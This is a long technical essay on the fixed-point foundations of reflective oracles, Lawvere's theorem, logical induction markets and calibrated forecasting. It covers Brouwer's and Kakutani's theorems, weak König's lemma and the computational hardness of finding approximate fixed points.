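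The search chooses a partial oracle that passes, then repeatedly chooses an extension that passes, backtracking whenever there is none. Each level k contains finitely many partial oracles, so the search backtracks to it only finitely often, and the choice at that level eventually becomes permanent. As k grows, the underestimates rise towards the true probabilities, so the limit of the permanent choices is a reflective oracle. Since a program can carry out the search, this oracle is limit-computable.

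Reflective oracles are therefore not, in general, halting oracles. Suppose a program could decide the halting problem using any reflective oracle. It could then do so using the limit-computable one. A halting oracle is enough to calculate a limit-computable quantity to within 1/3, so a program could use the limit-computable oracle to calculate how that oracle answers a query about the program itself, and then do the opposite. Because this program is deterministic, the oracle must give a definite answer about it, but that answer would be wrong, which is a contradiction.

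The tree also gives an upper bound on the power a reflective oracle needs. A program can list the possible extensions at each level and test them, so every oracle of PA degree can compute a path through the tree. By the low basis theorem, some reflective oracles are low, which is stronger than being limit-computable.

### Where the fixed-point theorem enters

The search works only if the tree has branches that reach every level. Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, but to show that such branches exist, they take a reflective oracle from the earlier existence theorem and round its answers. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to programs with more than two possible outputs and also rely on an oracle obtained from Kakutani's theorem.

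Nash's theorem for finite games can take its place. To reach level k, the construction uses only the first k queries and stops every program after k steps. A program that has not finished by then, or that makes a later query, returns 0. Every other call is treated as a query about the shortened programs. These programs form a finite, closed and bounded set, so a Nash equilibrium provides an oracle that is reflective on them. Rounding its answers gives a chain of partial oracles from level 1 to level k. They all pass the test, because the underestimates never exceed the shortened programs' actual probabilities. A version of weak König's lemma for trees with a known number of branches at each point then gives an infinite path.

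For each finite game, the base theory RCA₀ is enough. Sperner's lemma gives approximate equilibria, and the algebra of polynomial inequalities then guarantees an exact one. Only the last step, from branches of every finite length to an infinite path, needs more than RCA₀. Conversely, if programs may also consult a given infinite tree, the existence of a reflective oracle implies weak König's lemma, by the guessing argument. Over RCA₀, the existence of such oracles is therefore equivalent to weak König's lemma and to Brouwer's theorem.

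This logical strength doesn't come from self-reference, because the programs used in the guessing argument never call the oracle. An oracle that answered questions only about ordinary programs, but had to answer about every one of them, would also have PA degree. Self-reference adds the requirement that the answers agree with one another, and meeting that requirement means finding an equilibrium. A proof that reflective oracles exist can therefore replace the infinite-dimensional theorem with a finite one and a path through a tree, but it can't avoid proving that finite games have equilibria.

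### Approximate optimality

Brouwer's theorem can replace Kakutani's if the oracle's answers change continuously near the threshold. For example, the probability of a yes could rise linearly from 0 to 1 as the program's probability of returning 1 goes from p − δ to p + δ.

An agent loses little by using such an oracle. When it chooses between two actions with utilities between 0 and 1, it randomizes only if their expected utilities differ by less than 2δ. Its expected loss is greatest when they differ by δ. It then chooses the worse action a quarter of the time and loses δ/4 on average. With δ = 0.01, this is 0.25% of the range of utilities.

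A wide enough band allows an even simpler proof. In matching pennies, a small change in one player's probability of heads changes the other's by at most 1/(2δ) times as much. If δ is above 1/2, this factor is below 1, so the map is a contraction and iteration finds the fixed point. But the players then play poorly, because each sometimes chooses tails even when heads is certain to win.

Using a different theorem has little practical value when the band is narrow. The players' choices form an approximate equilibrium, which is still PPAD-hard to find when δ must be small. The oracle also still has PA degree, because its answers about ordinary programs that halt are unchanged when p is 1/2.

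### Time limits

An oracle can be computable if it has to be right only about programs that finish within a time limit. The post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* shows that giving each program its own limit is not enough to make the oracle computable. For example, a program can take a number n and run M for n steps. If M has not finished, the program asks the oracle about its own output on the input 2ⁿ. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only about n steps, so each program in the resulting chain can stay within its own limit, but together they follow M for as long as it runs.

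The post's solution is to fix a limit at the start and require every later query in the chain to stay within it. Only finitely many queries are short enough to matter, so one can compute the answers by searching for an equilibrium. A commenter points out that the post's existence proof is not rigorous. The theorem on finite, closed and bounded sets seems to fill the gap, if programs that exceed the limit receive some fixed output.

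These oracles can still solve hard problems. A program can perform a few steps of a long calculation and then ask the oracle about a program that continues from that point, which does the same. A program with little time can therefore carry out any calculation that fits in a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. One query can also reveal whether any of exponentially many strings solves a problem. The query is about a program that tests a randomly chosen string, and its threshold is lower than the probability of choosing any particular string. Time limits make the oracle's answers computable, but computing them takes very long because it must be at least as hard as solving all these problems.

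### Correlated answers

Correlated equilibria are another possible substitute for Nash equilibria. In matching pennies, let a mediator recommend heads to both players with probability a, heads to the first and tails to the second with probability b, the reverse with probability c, and tails to both with probability d. The first player wants the choices to match, so it will follow its recommendations only if a ≥ b and d ≥ c. The second wants them to differ, so it will follow its recommendations only if c ≥ a and b ≥ d. Together these conditions give a ≥ b ≥ d ≥ c ≥ a, so all four probabilities are 1/4.

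The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are always linear inequalities. In 1989, Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler used this to prove that correlated equilibria exist, using linear programming duality rather than a fixed-point theorem. A deviation is a rule such as "play tails when told heads". By duality, a correlated equilibrium exists if, for every way of assigning weights to the possible deviations, there is a joint plan under which their weighted total gain is zero or negative.

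To find one, we can treat the weights as the rates at which each player switches from one action to another. For each player separately, we then choose action probabilities that this switching leaves unchanged, which makes the gains and losses from deviating cancel out. These probabilities are also a fixed point, but of a linear map, so we can find them by solving linear equations.

The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* applies the idea to oracles because the set of reflective oracles is not convex. If a program returns the oracle's answer about itself at threshold 1/2, the probability of a yes can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The oracle may therefore have to jump between solutions when agents change their policies slightly, which makes the effects of a policy hard to analyse.

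A correlated oracle draws the answers to all queries from one joint distribution. Each query asks which of several options has the highest expected value. The distribution is reflective if every answer that can occur is correct given that it has occurred. An average of two reflective distributions is also reflective, so the set of reflective distributions is convex. For example, in the game where both players win if their coins match, the oracle can answer heads to both players half the time and tails to both the other half. This requires that a program's query not depend on the oracle's answer to that same query, which excludes programs like L.

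The post nevertheless uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that correlated oracles exist. Its proof finds a distribution in which the answers are independent, which amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's theorem is unnecessary for a finite set of programs with finitely many options each. If we treat each program as a player, its answer as an action, and the value of each option as a payoff, the conditions on the oracle are exactly those for a correlated equilibrium, so Hart and Schmeidler's argument applies.

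The post also conjectures that a fast algorithm can find approximately reflective distributions for finite sets of queries, as one can for approximate correlated equilibria of ordinary games. The correspondence with games supports this conjecture when the expected values are easy to calculate. Using reflective distributions is the only relaxation considered here that removes the nonlinear fixed point without making the agents much worse at choosing, but it excludes programs that ask about their own answers.

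### The converse Lawvere problem

Lawvere's theorem has a short, elementary proof, so it would be a simpler foundation for self-modelling agents than Brouwer's. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant asked whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0,1]. If we think of the points of X as agents, and of each function as a policy that gives the probability of acting when facing each agent, then every continuous policy would belong to some agent. Such a space, together with similar spaces for higher-dimensional cubes, would make Brouwer's theorem a consequence of Lawvere's.

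Sam Eisenstat answered a version of the question in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017). Eisenstat considered functions that a program can compute with a reflective oracle, instead of continuous functions. For ordinary programs, the diagonal argument rules out a computable table of all computable functions unless some entries are undefined.

Eisenstat uses a reflective oracle to convert any program into one that is certain to halt. The new program uses the oracle to estimate the old program's probability of returning 1 by repeated halving. At each stage it has an even chance of stopping with an output, and its chances of outputting 1 add up to the value that the halving approaches. If the old program was certain to halt, the new one returns 0 and 1 with the same probabilities. A single table of the converted programs' output probabilities therefore contains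 every function from whole numbers to [0,1] that is computable with the oracle, and the oracle can also be used to compute the table.

Eisenstat then derives Brouwer's theorem by taking a continuous map f from a cube to itself, encoding f in an ordinary oracle, and constructing a reflective oracle for programs that can consult the ordinary one. Applying f to the diagonal entries of the table gives a function computable with the reflective oracle, so this function also appears in the table. Lawvere's argument then gives a fixed point of f.

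This proof of Brouwer's theorem is circular, as Eisenstat acknowledges, because it uses Kakutani's theorem to obtain the reflective oracle. It is valuable as a reversal because it derives Brouwer's theorem directly from the existence of reflective oracles. Eisenstat considers the oracle version equally satisfying for studying reflective agents, but leaves Garrabrant's topological question open.

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*, argues that the space Garrabrant asked for does not exist, at least if the space of functions has the topology that Lawvere's theorem requires. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so McCallum reasons that the required map would provide fixed points even in a model of RCA₀ where weak König's lemma fails. He then tries to derive a contradiction from a continuous map of [0,1] into itself that has no fixed point in this model. But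 RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, so every such map has a fixed point there. Brouwer's theorem needs weak König's lemma only in dimension two and above. The argument therefore does not rule out Garrabrant's space.

McCallum also proposes a way to derive Brouwer's theorem from a more general version of Lawvere's. The derivation uses two topologies, one finer than the other, on the same set of uncountably long sequences of 0s and 1s. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) stresses that the method needs an additional condition, which allows the diagonal function to pass from the finer topology to the coarser one. The existence of a continuous map onto the space of functions does not guarantee this condition.

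McCallum's proof can't be right as it stands. McCallum assumes that the space of values is contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point, but adds that the proof makes no essential use of this assumption. A circle meets all the other conditions, so the proof would also show that every continuous map from a circle to itself has a fixed point. But rotating a circle by a half-turn moves every point.

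The topological problem thus still appears to be open in late 2026. The survey describes McCallum's proposal without reproducing the proofs. The closest positive result is by Bauer and Hanson, who construct a topos (a type of category with its own internal logic) that has only countably many real numbers. Eisenstat had expected a similar category to make the analogy between oracles and topology exact. In the December 2026 version of their paper, Bauer and Hanson prove that the whole numbers in this topos map onto the set of all sequences of numbers in [0,1]. Lawvere's theorem requires this kind of map, and Brouwer's theorem follows in every finite dimension.

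Inside this universe, Bauer and Hanson use Brouwer's theorem to prove that every countable covering of [0,1] by open intervals with rational endpoints has a finite subcovering. They turn the covering into a map of part of the square, and this map has a fixed point only if finitely many of the intervals cover [0,1]. In ordinary mathematics, this form of the Heine–Borel theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma, so the short derivation from Lawvere's theorem still needs a principle of that strength.

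## Logical induction and the search for market prices

The reflection scheme and reflective oracles give all their answers at once, and no program can compute a complete set of them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an ordinary program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. The program revises these probabilities every day by searching for an approximate fixed point. They may be incoherent on any given day and become coherent only in the limit.

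### Shares in sentences

The construction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.7 for φ means anyone may buy or sell such shares at 70 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists the theorems of some theory, such as Peano arithmetic.

A trader is a program that writes a formula for its orders each day. The formula takes all prices up to and including today's and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy, with negative numbers for sales. It must be continuous, so a tiny change in prices can change an order only slightly. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to write the formula for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For example, an efficient trader can compare the prices of φ and "not not φ" every day, buy the cheaper one and sell the other, without using the meaning of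 φ.

Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so it is not obvious what a trader's shares in them are worth. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed so far true. Each labelling gives a possible value for the trader's holdings. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

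Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a fixed sum until the prover lists the theorem, and gains 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will settle. If the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, a trader might buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover lists "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would price provability, not truth.

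Many properties follow from this criterion. The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are coherent and lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price on day n of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.1 as n grows. An inductor can also learn patterns long before the prover confirms them. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the price on day n of the sentence saying that its nth output is one of these approaches 1 as n grows, however long the program takes to produce that output.

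### From many traders to one

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm has to set prices that none of infinitely many efficient traders can exploit. It combines these traders into a single trader whose gains would be unlimited if any of theirs were, and then sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

The algorithm gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than that. Without budgets, the losses of bad traders could hide the gains of a good one when everyone's orders are added up. IssaRice's *Logical inductor construction* gives an example of a trader with $10 whose order would lose $30 under one truth assignment and $50 under another. The algorithm multiplies the order by 10/50, so the trader loses at most $10 in either case. An order that the trader can afford under every assignment goes through unchanged.

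Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the algorithm runs a copy of each trader with every whole number of dollars as its budget. It lists all efficient traders by pairing each program with each possible time limit, and lets the kth trader join on day k. The algorithm multiplies the orders of the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b), so all the copies together can lose at most $2. If some trader exploits the market, one of its copies has a large enough budget to do so too. That copy's gains grow without limit even after scaling, and the other copies can't lose enough to offset them.

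### The price map

The remaining task is to set today's prices so that the combined trader gains almost nothing today. Its orders depend on the prices, so the prices can't simply be chosen to suit the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues use a map that takes a list of prices and returns an adjusted list. If p is the price of a sentence and t is the number of shares ordered when the prices are as listed, the adjusted price is

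max(0, min(1, p + t)).

The map adds the trader's order for each sentence to that sentence's price, then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. This raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. The map is continuous because the trader's orders depend continuously on the prices. The trader orders only finitely many sentences on any day, so the possible prices form a finite-dimensional cube, and Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point.

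At a fixed point, the price p of each sentence satisfies p = max(0, min(1, p + t)), where t is the number of shares the trader buys (negative if it sells). If p is strictly between 0 and 1, then t must be 0, so the trader doesn't trade that sentence. If p is 1, the trader may be buying, but it pays $1 for shares that can't be worth more than $1. If p is 0, the trader may be selling, but it gets nothing for its shares. Today's trades therefore can't make a profit under any truth assignment. This is the fixed-point lemma of Garrabrant and colleagues. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher 2017) calls the resulting prices the trader's "fair prices".

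In the simplest case, there is one sentence, and the trader's order at price p is 0.6 − p. The trader buys when the price is below 60 cents and sells when it is above. The map returns p + (0.6 − p), which is 0.6 for any starting price, so the fixed point is 0.6 and one adjustment reaches it.

Repeated adjustment can fail with two sentences. Suppose their prices are p and q, and the trader orders 0.5 − q of the first and p − 0.5 of the second. The trader then buys the first sentence when q is below 0.5, and buys the second when p is above 0.5. Both orders are zero at (0.5, 0.5), and this is the only fixed point. For example, p can't be 1, because the trader would then buy the second sentence until q was also 1, and at that price it would sell the first.

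Applying the map repeatedly from (0.6, 0.5) moves the prices to (0.6, 0.6), (0.5, 0.7), (0.3, 0.7), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1). They circle the fixed point (0.5, 0.5), and each step multiplies their distance from it by √2 until they reach the edge of the square. They then go round the edge forever, returning to the same point every eight steps. If each adjustment is only a fraction ε of the order, the distance still grows, by a factor of √(1 + ε²) per step.

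This is the same circular pattern as in matching pennies. One could instead find the price of a single sentence by repeated halving, but there is no such simple method for arbitrary continuous orders on two or more sentences.

### A search that is certain to end

The algorithm goes through all lists of rational prices, one after another, and stops at the first list that limits the combined trader's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars under every truth assignment. It doesn't use the price map to compute prices, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that the search will end. At an exact fixed point the gain is at most zero, and since the orders are continuous, it stays below 2^(−n) at nearby prices, some of which are rational.

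In the example with the order 0.6 − p, suppose the search tries simple fractions first. On day 3 the tolerance is 12.5 cents. At a price of 1/2 the trader buys a tenth of a share and gains 5 cents if the sentence is true, so the search can stop there. On day 10 the tolerance is about a tenth of a cent, so the search continues to 3/5.

The tolerances for all days add up to $1, so the combined trader never gains more than $1. So no efficient trader can exploit the market, and the prices form a logical inductor. Since approximate fixed points are enough, the price search doesn't require weak König's lemma.

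The fixed-point lemma is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem if it covers all continuous orders. Let f be any continuous map of the cube into itself, and let the orders be f(p) − p, where p is now the whole list of prices. If f raises the price of a sentence by d, the trader buys d shares at a price of at most 1 − d, and gains at least d² if the sentence is true. If f lowers the price by d, the trader sells d shares at a price of at least d, and gains at least d² if the sentence is false. The lemma covers every truth assignment, even inconsistent ones, so it covers the one under which all these gains occur. Prices that rule out any gain must therefore be a fixed point of f.

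The same calculation shows why the search is slow. If the possible gain is at most 2^(−n), then f moves the prices by a distance of at most 2^(−n/2), so the search has found an approximate fixed point of f. The traders' formulas may use addition, multiplication and maxima, which are enough to express piecewise linear maps. A fast method for pricing every order of this kind would therefore solve PPAD-hard problems. Blind search through rational prices is much slower than this hardness result requires. Enforcing the budgets adds more time, because it requires checking truth assignments, whose number can double with each new sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use.

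Although each day's prices are computable, no program can compute how long they take to become accurate. Suppose a program could compute, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. One could then test whether φ is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin and a day after the computed one on which the price of φ is outside that margin. If φ is not provable, its price converges to something below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always end, which would decide provability, but no algorithm can do that for theories like Peano arithmetic. The limiting prices, like all coherent probabilities, are uncomputable, but they are limit-computable because the computable daily prices converge to them.

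### Sentences about their own price

Let χₙ be a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price on day n is below 50 cents, χₙ is true and its shares are too cheap; otherwise, χₙ is false and its shares are too expensive. If a trader could buy one share in the first case and sell one in the second, the market would have no suitable price. But a trader can only approximate this strategy, because its order must vary continuously with the price and so pass through zero between buying and selling.

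Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 50 cents as n grows. If the price were below 49 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would all be true, and an efficient trader could keep buying them at a discount. If it were above 51 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could keep selling false sentences. The same argument works for any positive margin and any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 dollar.

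For a threshold of 80 cents, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. The price must also look to these traders about 80% likely to be below the threshold, since otherwise they could profit by buying or selling at that price. The proportion of true sentences in the sequence therefore comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again. Stronger forms of calibration depend on how soon the forecaster learns the outcomes.

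Under the reflection scheme, the agent's uncertainty about its own probability for such a sentence is infinitesimal, while a logical inductor's uncertainty is finite and shrinks over time. The price of χₙ on day n is an ordinary rational number, so the sentence is either true or false. Once the prover has repeated the calculation, the price moves to $1 or $0.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) attribute the escape from paradox to probabilistic beliefs, while their longer paper emphasizes the traders' continuity. Both are necessary here, as they were for predictors with answers between 0 and 1. Traders could also have thresholds if they left their behaviour at the threshold open, as a reflective oracle does. In a variant that Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, a trader submits a set of acceptable orders instead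 of a single one. At exactly 50 cents, the trader in the example would accept any order between buying one share and selling one, including no trade. The proof then uses Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's.

The argument about χₙ also shows that every logical inductor has to find approximate fixed points, whatever algorithm it uses. Take a map f from the square to itself that traders' formulas can express. As in the derivation of Brouwer's theorem from the reflection scheme, choose two sentences for each day, each equivalent to "f would raise today's price of this sentence". If f moved either price by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could exploit the market by buying the true sentences or selling the false ones. The amount by which f moves the two prices must therefore shrink towards zero.

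### Today's prices and yesterday's

This last argument uses sentences about prices, but the algorithm would need a fixed point even if no sentence mentioned them. It needs one because today's orders depend on today's prices, which the algorithm sets based on those orders. In the example that spirals, the two sentences could be about prime numbers or the weather.

Suppose traders see only yesterday's prices and may place only orders they can afford at any price. Today's orders are then fixed numbers, so the market can set today's prices without any search. It charges the combined trader $1 for every sentence it buys and pays it nothing for every sentence it sells. The combined trader never gains anything, so no efficient trader of this kind can exploit the market. The market doesn't need a fixed point, even though the language can still contain sentences about today's prices.

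The resulting prices are useless as probabilities because they are always 0 or 1. The market can't price a guess about a digit of π at 10 cents, for example. If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its price either keeps jumping or settles at 0 or 1, while a logical inductor's price settles strictly between them. The price of χₙ can also be wrong every day. If the combined trader buys χₙ, the price is $1, so the sentence is false and the trader loses its money. If it sells, the price is $0, so the sentence is true and the trader must pay out $1 for a share it sold for nothing. Traders may know that the price of χₙ is always wrong, but they can't profit because they have to place their orders before they know whether it will be too high or too low.

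Between these two extremes, a trader placing an order for a sentence could see today's price for that sentence and yesterday's prices for all others. The market could then find each price separately by halving, except that budgets link the orders together. This would be enough to price χₙ at about 50 cents, because χₙ refers only to its own price. But traders could no longer compare today's prices with each other. If φ and its negation both cost 60 cents, a trader who sees both prices can sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. A trader who has to decide on each order separately can't be sure that the opportunity still exists.

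Garrabrant and colleagues regard being able to compare prices as an important advantage over methods that average experts' forecasts, such as Solomonoff's. A trader can correct an inconsistency in the market without a forecast of its own. Each trader can therefore be simple, and the market combines many small pieces of logical knowledge. Traders can do this because they see today's prices, but letting them see those prices requires a multidimensional price search.

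### Other markets

*Bounded oracle induction*, a post that rebuilds logical induction with a time-limited reflective oracle, clearly shows where the fixed point comes from. Every trader divides $1 among the possible worlds, which are long strings of bits. The market's probability for each world is a weighted average of the traders' bets on it, plus a small uniform share. When the true world becomes known, each trader receives its bet on that world divided by the market's probability for that world.

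In this design, a trader names a condition, and its dollar is spread over the worlds that satisfy the condition in proportion to the market's probabilities. If the market gives the condition a probability of 0.25, the trader receives $4 if the condition holds and nothing otherwise, just as if it had spent $1 on shares at 25 cents. The market's probabilities therefore appear in their own definition. If each trader instead divided its dollar among worlds in advance, the market would only have to compute an average. The post uses the oracle to answer questions about the market's probabilities, so the search for prices becomes a search for reflective answers. The post leaves open whether the resulting inductor has all the properties of the original.

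*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows that the prices of any logical inductor, however it works, are also the prices of some market that contains all the efficient traders. The proof adds a trader who always places the opposite of everyone else's combined order, so that purchases and sales balance at the given prices. This trader never runs out of money, because its losses are the others' gains, which are bounded if the prices can't be exploited. The proof avoids a price search only because it starts from prices that some inductor has already found.

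The fixed point doesn't depend on classical logic either. Logical induction uses classical logic to value shares, but a market can trade any goods whose prices stay between $0 and $1. Instead of using truth assignments, its market maker can follow a rule of accepting every exchange on which it can't lose money. For example, it would give up a ticket that pays $1 only if it rains after a cloudy morning to get one that pays $1 if it rains at all. Such rules determine which logical relations hold among the prices. As long as traders respond to today's prices, the market maker still has to find prices consistent with their responses.

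## Forecasting with and without fixed points

A market maker has to find prices that suit the orders those prices attract. Someone who forecasts rain faces a simpler problem of this kind, where it is fairly clear when a fixed point is necessary. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. To measure this, one groups the days by forecast, compares each group's forecast with how often it rained in that group, and averages the differences over all days. The forecaster aims to bring this average close to zero even if an adversary controls the weather.

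No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence of weather. If it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, each forecast differs by at least 50 percentage points from how often it rains on days with that forecast. An adversary who has the forecaster's program can run it each morning and arrange this weather. Perchet (2018) recounts in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences* that Oakes and Dawid proved that every deterministic forecaster fails on some sequence, and that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that randomized forecasters can succeed on all of them.

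### Random forecasts and the minimax theorem

Foster and Vohra's forecaster draws each forecast at random. The adversary may know the probabilities but has to choose the weather without seeing the draw. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple procedure of this kind. Let the permitted forecasts be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the record of one forecast is exactly right so far, the procedure announces that forecast. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has so far been too low and the higher too high. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 can only be too low and a forecast of 1 can only be too high.

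Suppose the pair is 0.3 and 0.4, and the forecaster has used each of them 20 times. It rained on 8 of the days with a forecast of 0.3, a frequency of 0.4, so that forecast was too low by 0.1. It rained on 7 of the days with a forecast of 0.4, a frequency of 0.35, so that forecast was too high by 0.05. To make the two errors cancel on average, the forecaster announces 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3, since 1/3 × 0.1 = 2/3 × 0.05.

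To see why this works, count surplus rainy days. A forecast of 0.3 should have had 6 rainy days in 20 and had 8, a surplus of 2. A forecast of 0.4 should have had 8 and had 7, a surplus of −1. The forecaster wants to keep the sum of the squared surpluses small. A day's weather changes this sum by roughly 2 × surplus × (outcome − forecast), where the outcome is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day:

| | Forecast 0.3 | Forecast 0.4 | Average |
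|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +2.8 | −1.2 | +0.13 |
| Dry | −1.2 | +0.8 | +0.13 |

The adversary could do damage if either forecast were certain to be made, but against the random mixture both kinds of weather have the same small effect. The remaining 0.13 comes from the gap between 0.3 and 0.4, and a finer grid reduces it. Foster and Hart prove that with steps of 1/N, the long-run calibration error is at most 1/(2N), which is 0.05 here.

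If the forecaster has to predict rain in several cities, each forecast is a list of numbers, and finding neighbouring forecasts whose errors cancel requires Brouwer's theorem. If the forecaster may also randomize between forecasts that are far apart, John von Neumann's minimax theorem is enough. It applies to finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player who knows the opponent's random strategy can always guarantee a certain expected payoff, then the player also has a single random strategy that guarantees at least that payoff against every strategy of the opponent. A forecaster who knew the adversary's probabilities for today's weather could announce the nearest permitted forecast. By the minimax theorem, some random forecast therefore works without this knowledge, and linear programming can find it.

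Even linear programming is unnecessary. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) describes a forecaster that only takes averages. Each day it computes a weighted average of the past weather, with weight 1 for yesterday, 1/3 for the day before, 1/5 for the day before that, and so on, and adds the result to a list. It then draws its forecast at random from the list, using the same weights to favour recent entries.

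### Deterministic forecasts and Brouwer's theorem

The usual calibration test, which deterministic forecasters fail, is very sensitive to small differences between forecasts. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, imagine a forecaster who says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The test treats these as two bad forecasts. But anyone who uses the forecasts would regard them both as 30%, and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, which is 30%.

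Continuous calibration, which Foster and Hart introduced in 2021, divides each forecast among several overlapping groups, in shares that vary continuously with the forecast. With groups centred on 0.3 and 0.4, for example, a forecast of 0.32 might count 80% towards the first and 20% towards the second. A deterministic forecaster can pass this test. If an adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. The weather then alternates too, so it rains on half of the days with a forecast close to 50%.

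A general procedure has to work against every adversary. For each group, it keeps a running total of past errors (outcome minus forecast), multiplied by each day's share in the group. For a possible forecast c, let f(c) be the average of these totals, weighted by c's shares in the groups. If there are several events to forecast, c and f(c) are lists of numbers. The procedure announces a forecast y for which

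f(y) · (x − y) ≤ 0 for every possible outcome x,

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Today's error then never reinforces the past errors of similar forecasts. For a single event, the sum of the squared totals grows by at most 1 a day, so after 10,000 days no total exceeds 100, or 1% of the number of days.

For rain in one city, finding y is easy. In the earlier example, the surplus was 2 at 0.3 and −1 at 0.4, so a straight line between these two points crosses zero at about 0.367. The deterministic forecaster announces 0.367, which is also the average of the random forecast. In higher dimensions, Foster and Hart use Brouwer's theorem. They show that the inequality holds at any fixed point of the map that adds f(c) to c and then moves to the nearest permitted forecast. They also derive Brouwer's theorem from the existence of such a y.

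The exact fixed point is convenient but not necessary. Approximate fixed points are enough, because small errors in the inequality don't matter if they shrink over time. The procedure therefore does not need weak König's lemma. The remaining question is how long it takes to find approximate fixed points.

### Forecasts that the event can depend on

Anyone with the program can compute a deterministic forecast in advance, so any calibration the procedure guarantees still holds if the forecast is made public before the event. Foster and Hart call this property leakiness. The random procedure lacks this property. If the adversary in the example above can see the draw, it can choose rain after 0.3 and a dry day after 0.4. The sum of squares then rises by 2.8 or 0.8, about 1.47 on average, instead of 0.13.

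An agent that predicts its own acts needs leakiness if it uses the prediction to decide what to do. Suppose it draws a forecast of the probability that it will act, and acts if the forecast is below 1/2. The draw can't be secret, because the agent's decision depends on it. If the agent hid the draw from the part of itself that makes decisions, an ordinary random forecast would be enough, but the forecast could no longer guide the decision. A decision that depends only on the probabilities of the possible forecasts, and not on the draw, also causes no difficulty.

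Leakiness makes calibration harder because it requires finding fixed points. Suppose an agent responds to a forecast c with g(c), where g is continuous. The responses to forecasts close to c are then all close to g(c), and so is their average. Calibration requires this average to be close to c, so most forecasts must be approximate fixed points of g, whatever method the forecaster uses. Foster and Hart observe in their 2018 paper that standard calibration procedures, by contrast, find only fixed points of linear maps.

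The two kinds of calibration also lead to different behaviour in games. If players repeatedly choose best replies to random calibrated forecasts of each other's actions, their average play over time approaches the set of correlated equilibria. If they instead share a deterministic, continuously calibrated forecast, and their replies are continuous and nearly optimal, they play an approximate Nash equilibrium in almost every round. The forecast must be close to the strategies players choose in response to it, so each player replies almost optimally to the others' actual strategies.

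### The theorem of Hazan and Kakade

In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) turned this connection into a result about running time. Weak calibration is a deterministic version of calibration that divides the set of possible forecasts into small cells and shares each forecast among the corners of its cell. Let d be the number of possible outcomes and ε the cell size. If, for some constant c > 0, an algorithm could always reduce the weak calibration error to ε^c in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, then a randomized algorithm could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, which researchers consider very unlikely.

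The proof uses the forecasting algorithm to find an approximate Nash equilibrium of any game between two players with d actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1:

1. The algorithm forecasts the players' next pair of actions by giving a probability to each of the d² pairs. This includes a forecast for each player separately.
2. Each player replies to the forecast about the other. Since best replies can jump, the player averages its best replies to all forecasts in a small cube around the actual one, which makes the reply continuous.
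3. A random draw from the two replies determines a pair of actions, which the algorithm receives as the outcome of that round.
4. After many rounds, one picks a past round at random, and then a corner of the cell that contains its forecast, with probabilities equal to the corner's shares. The players' replies to the forecast at that corner are the result.

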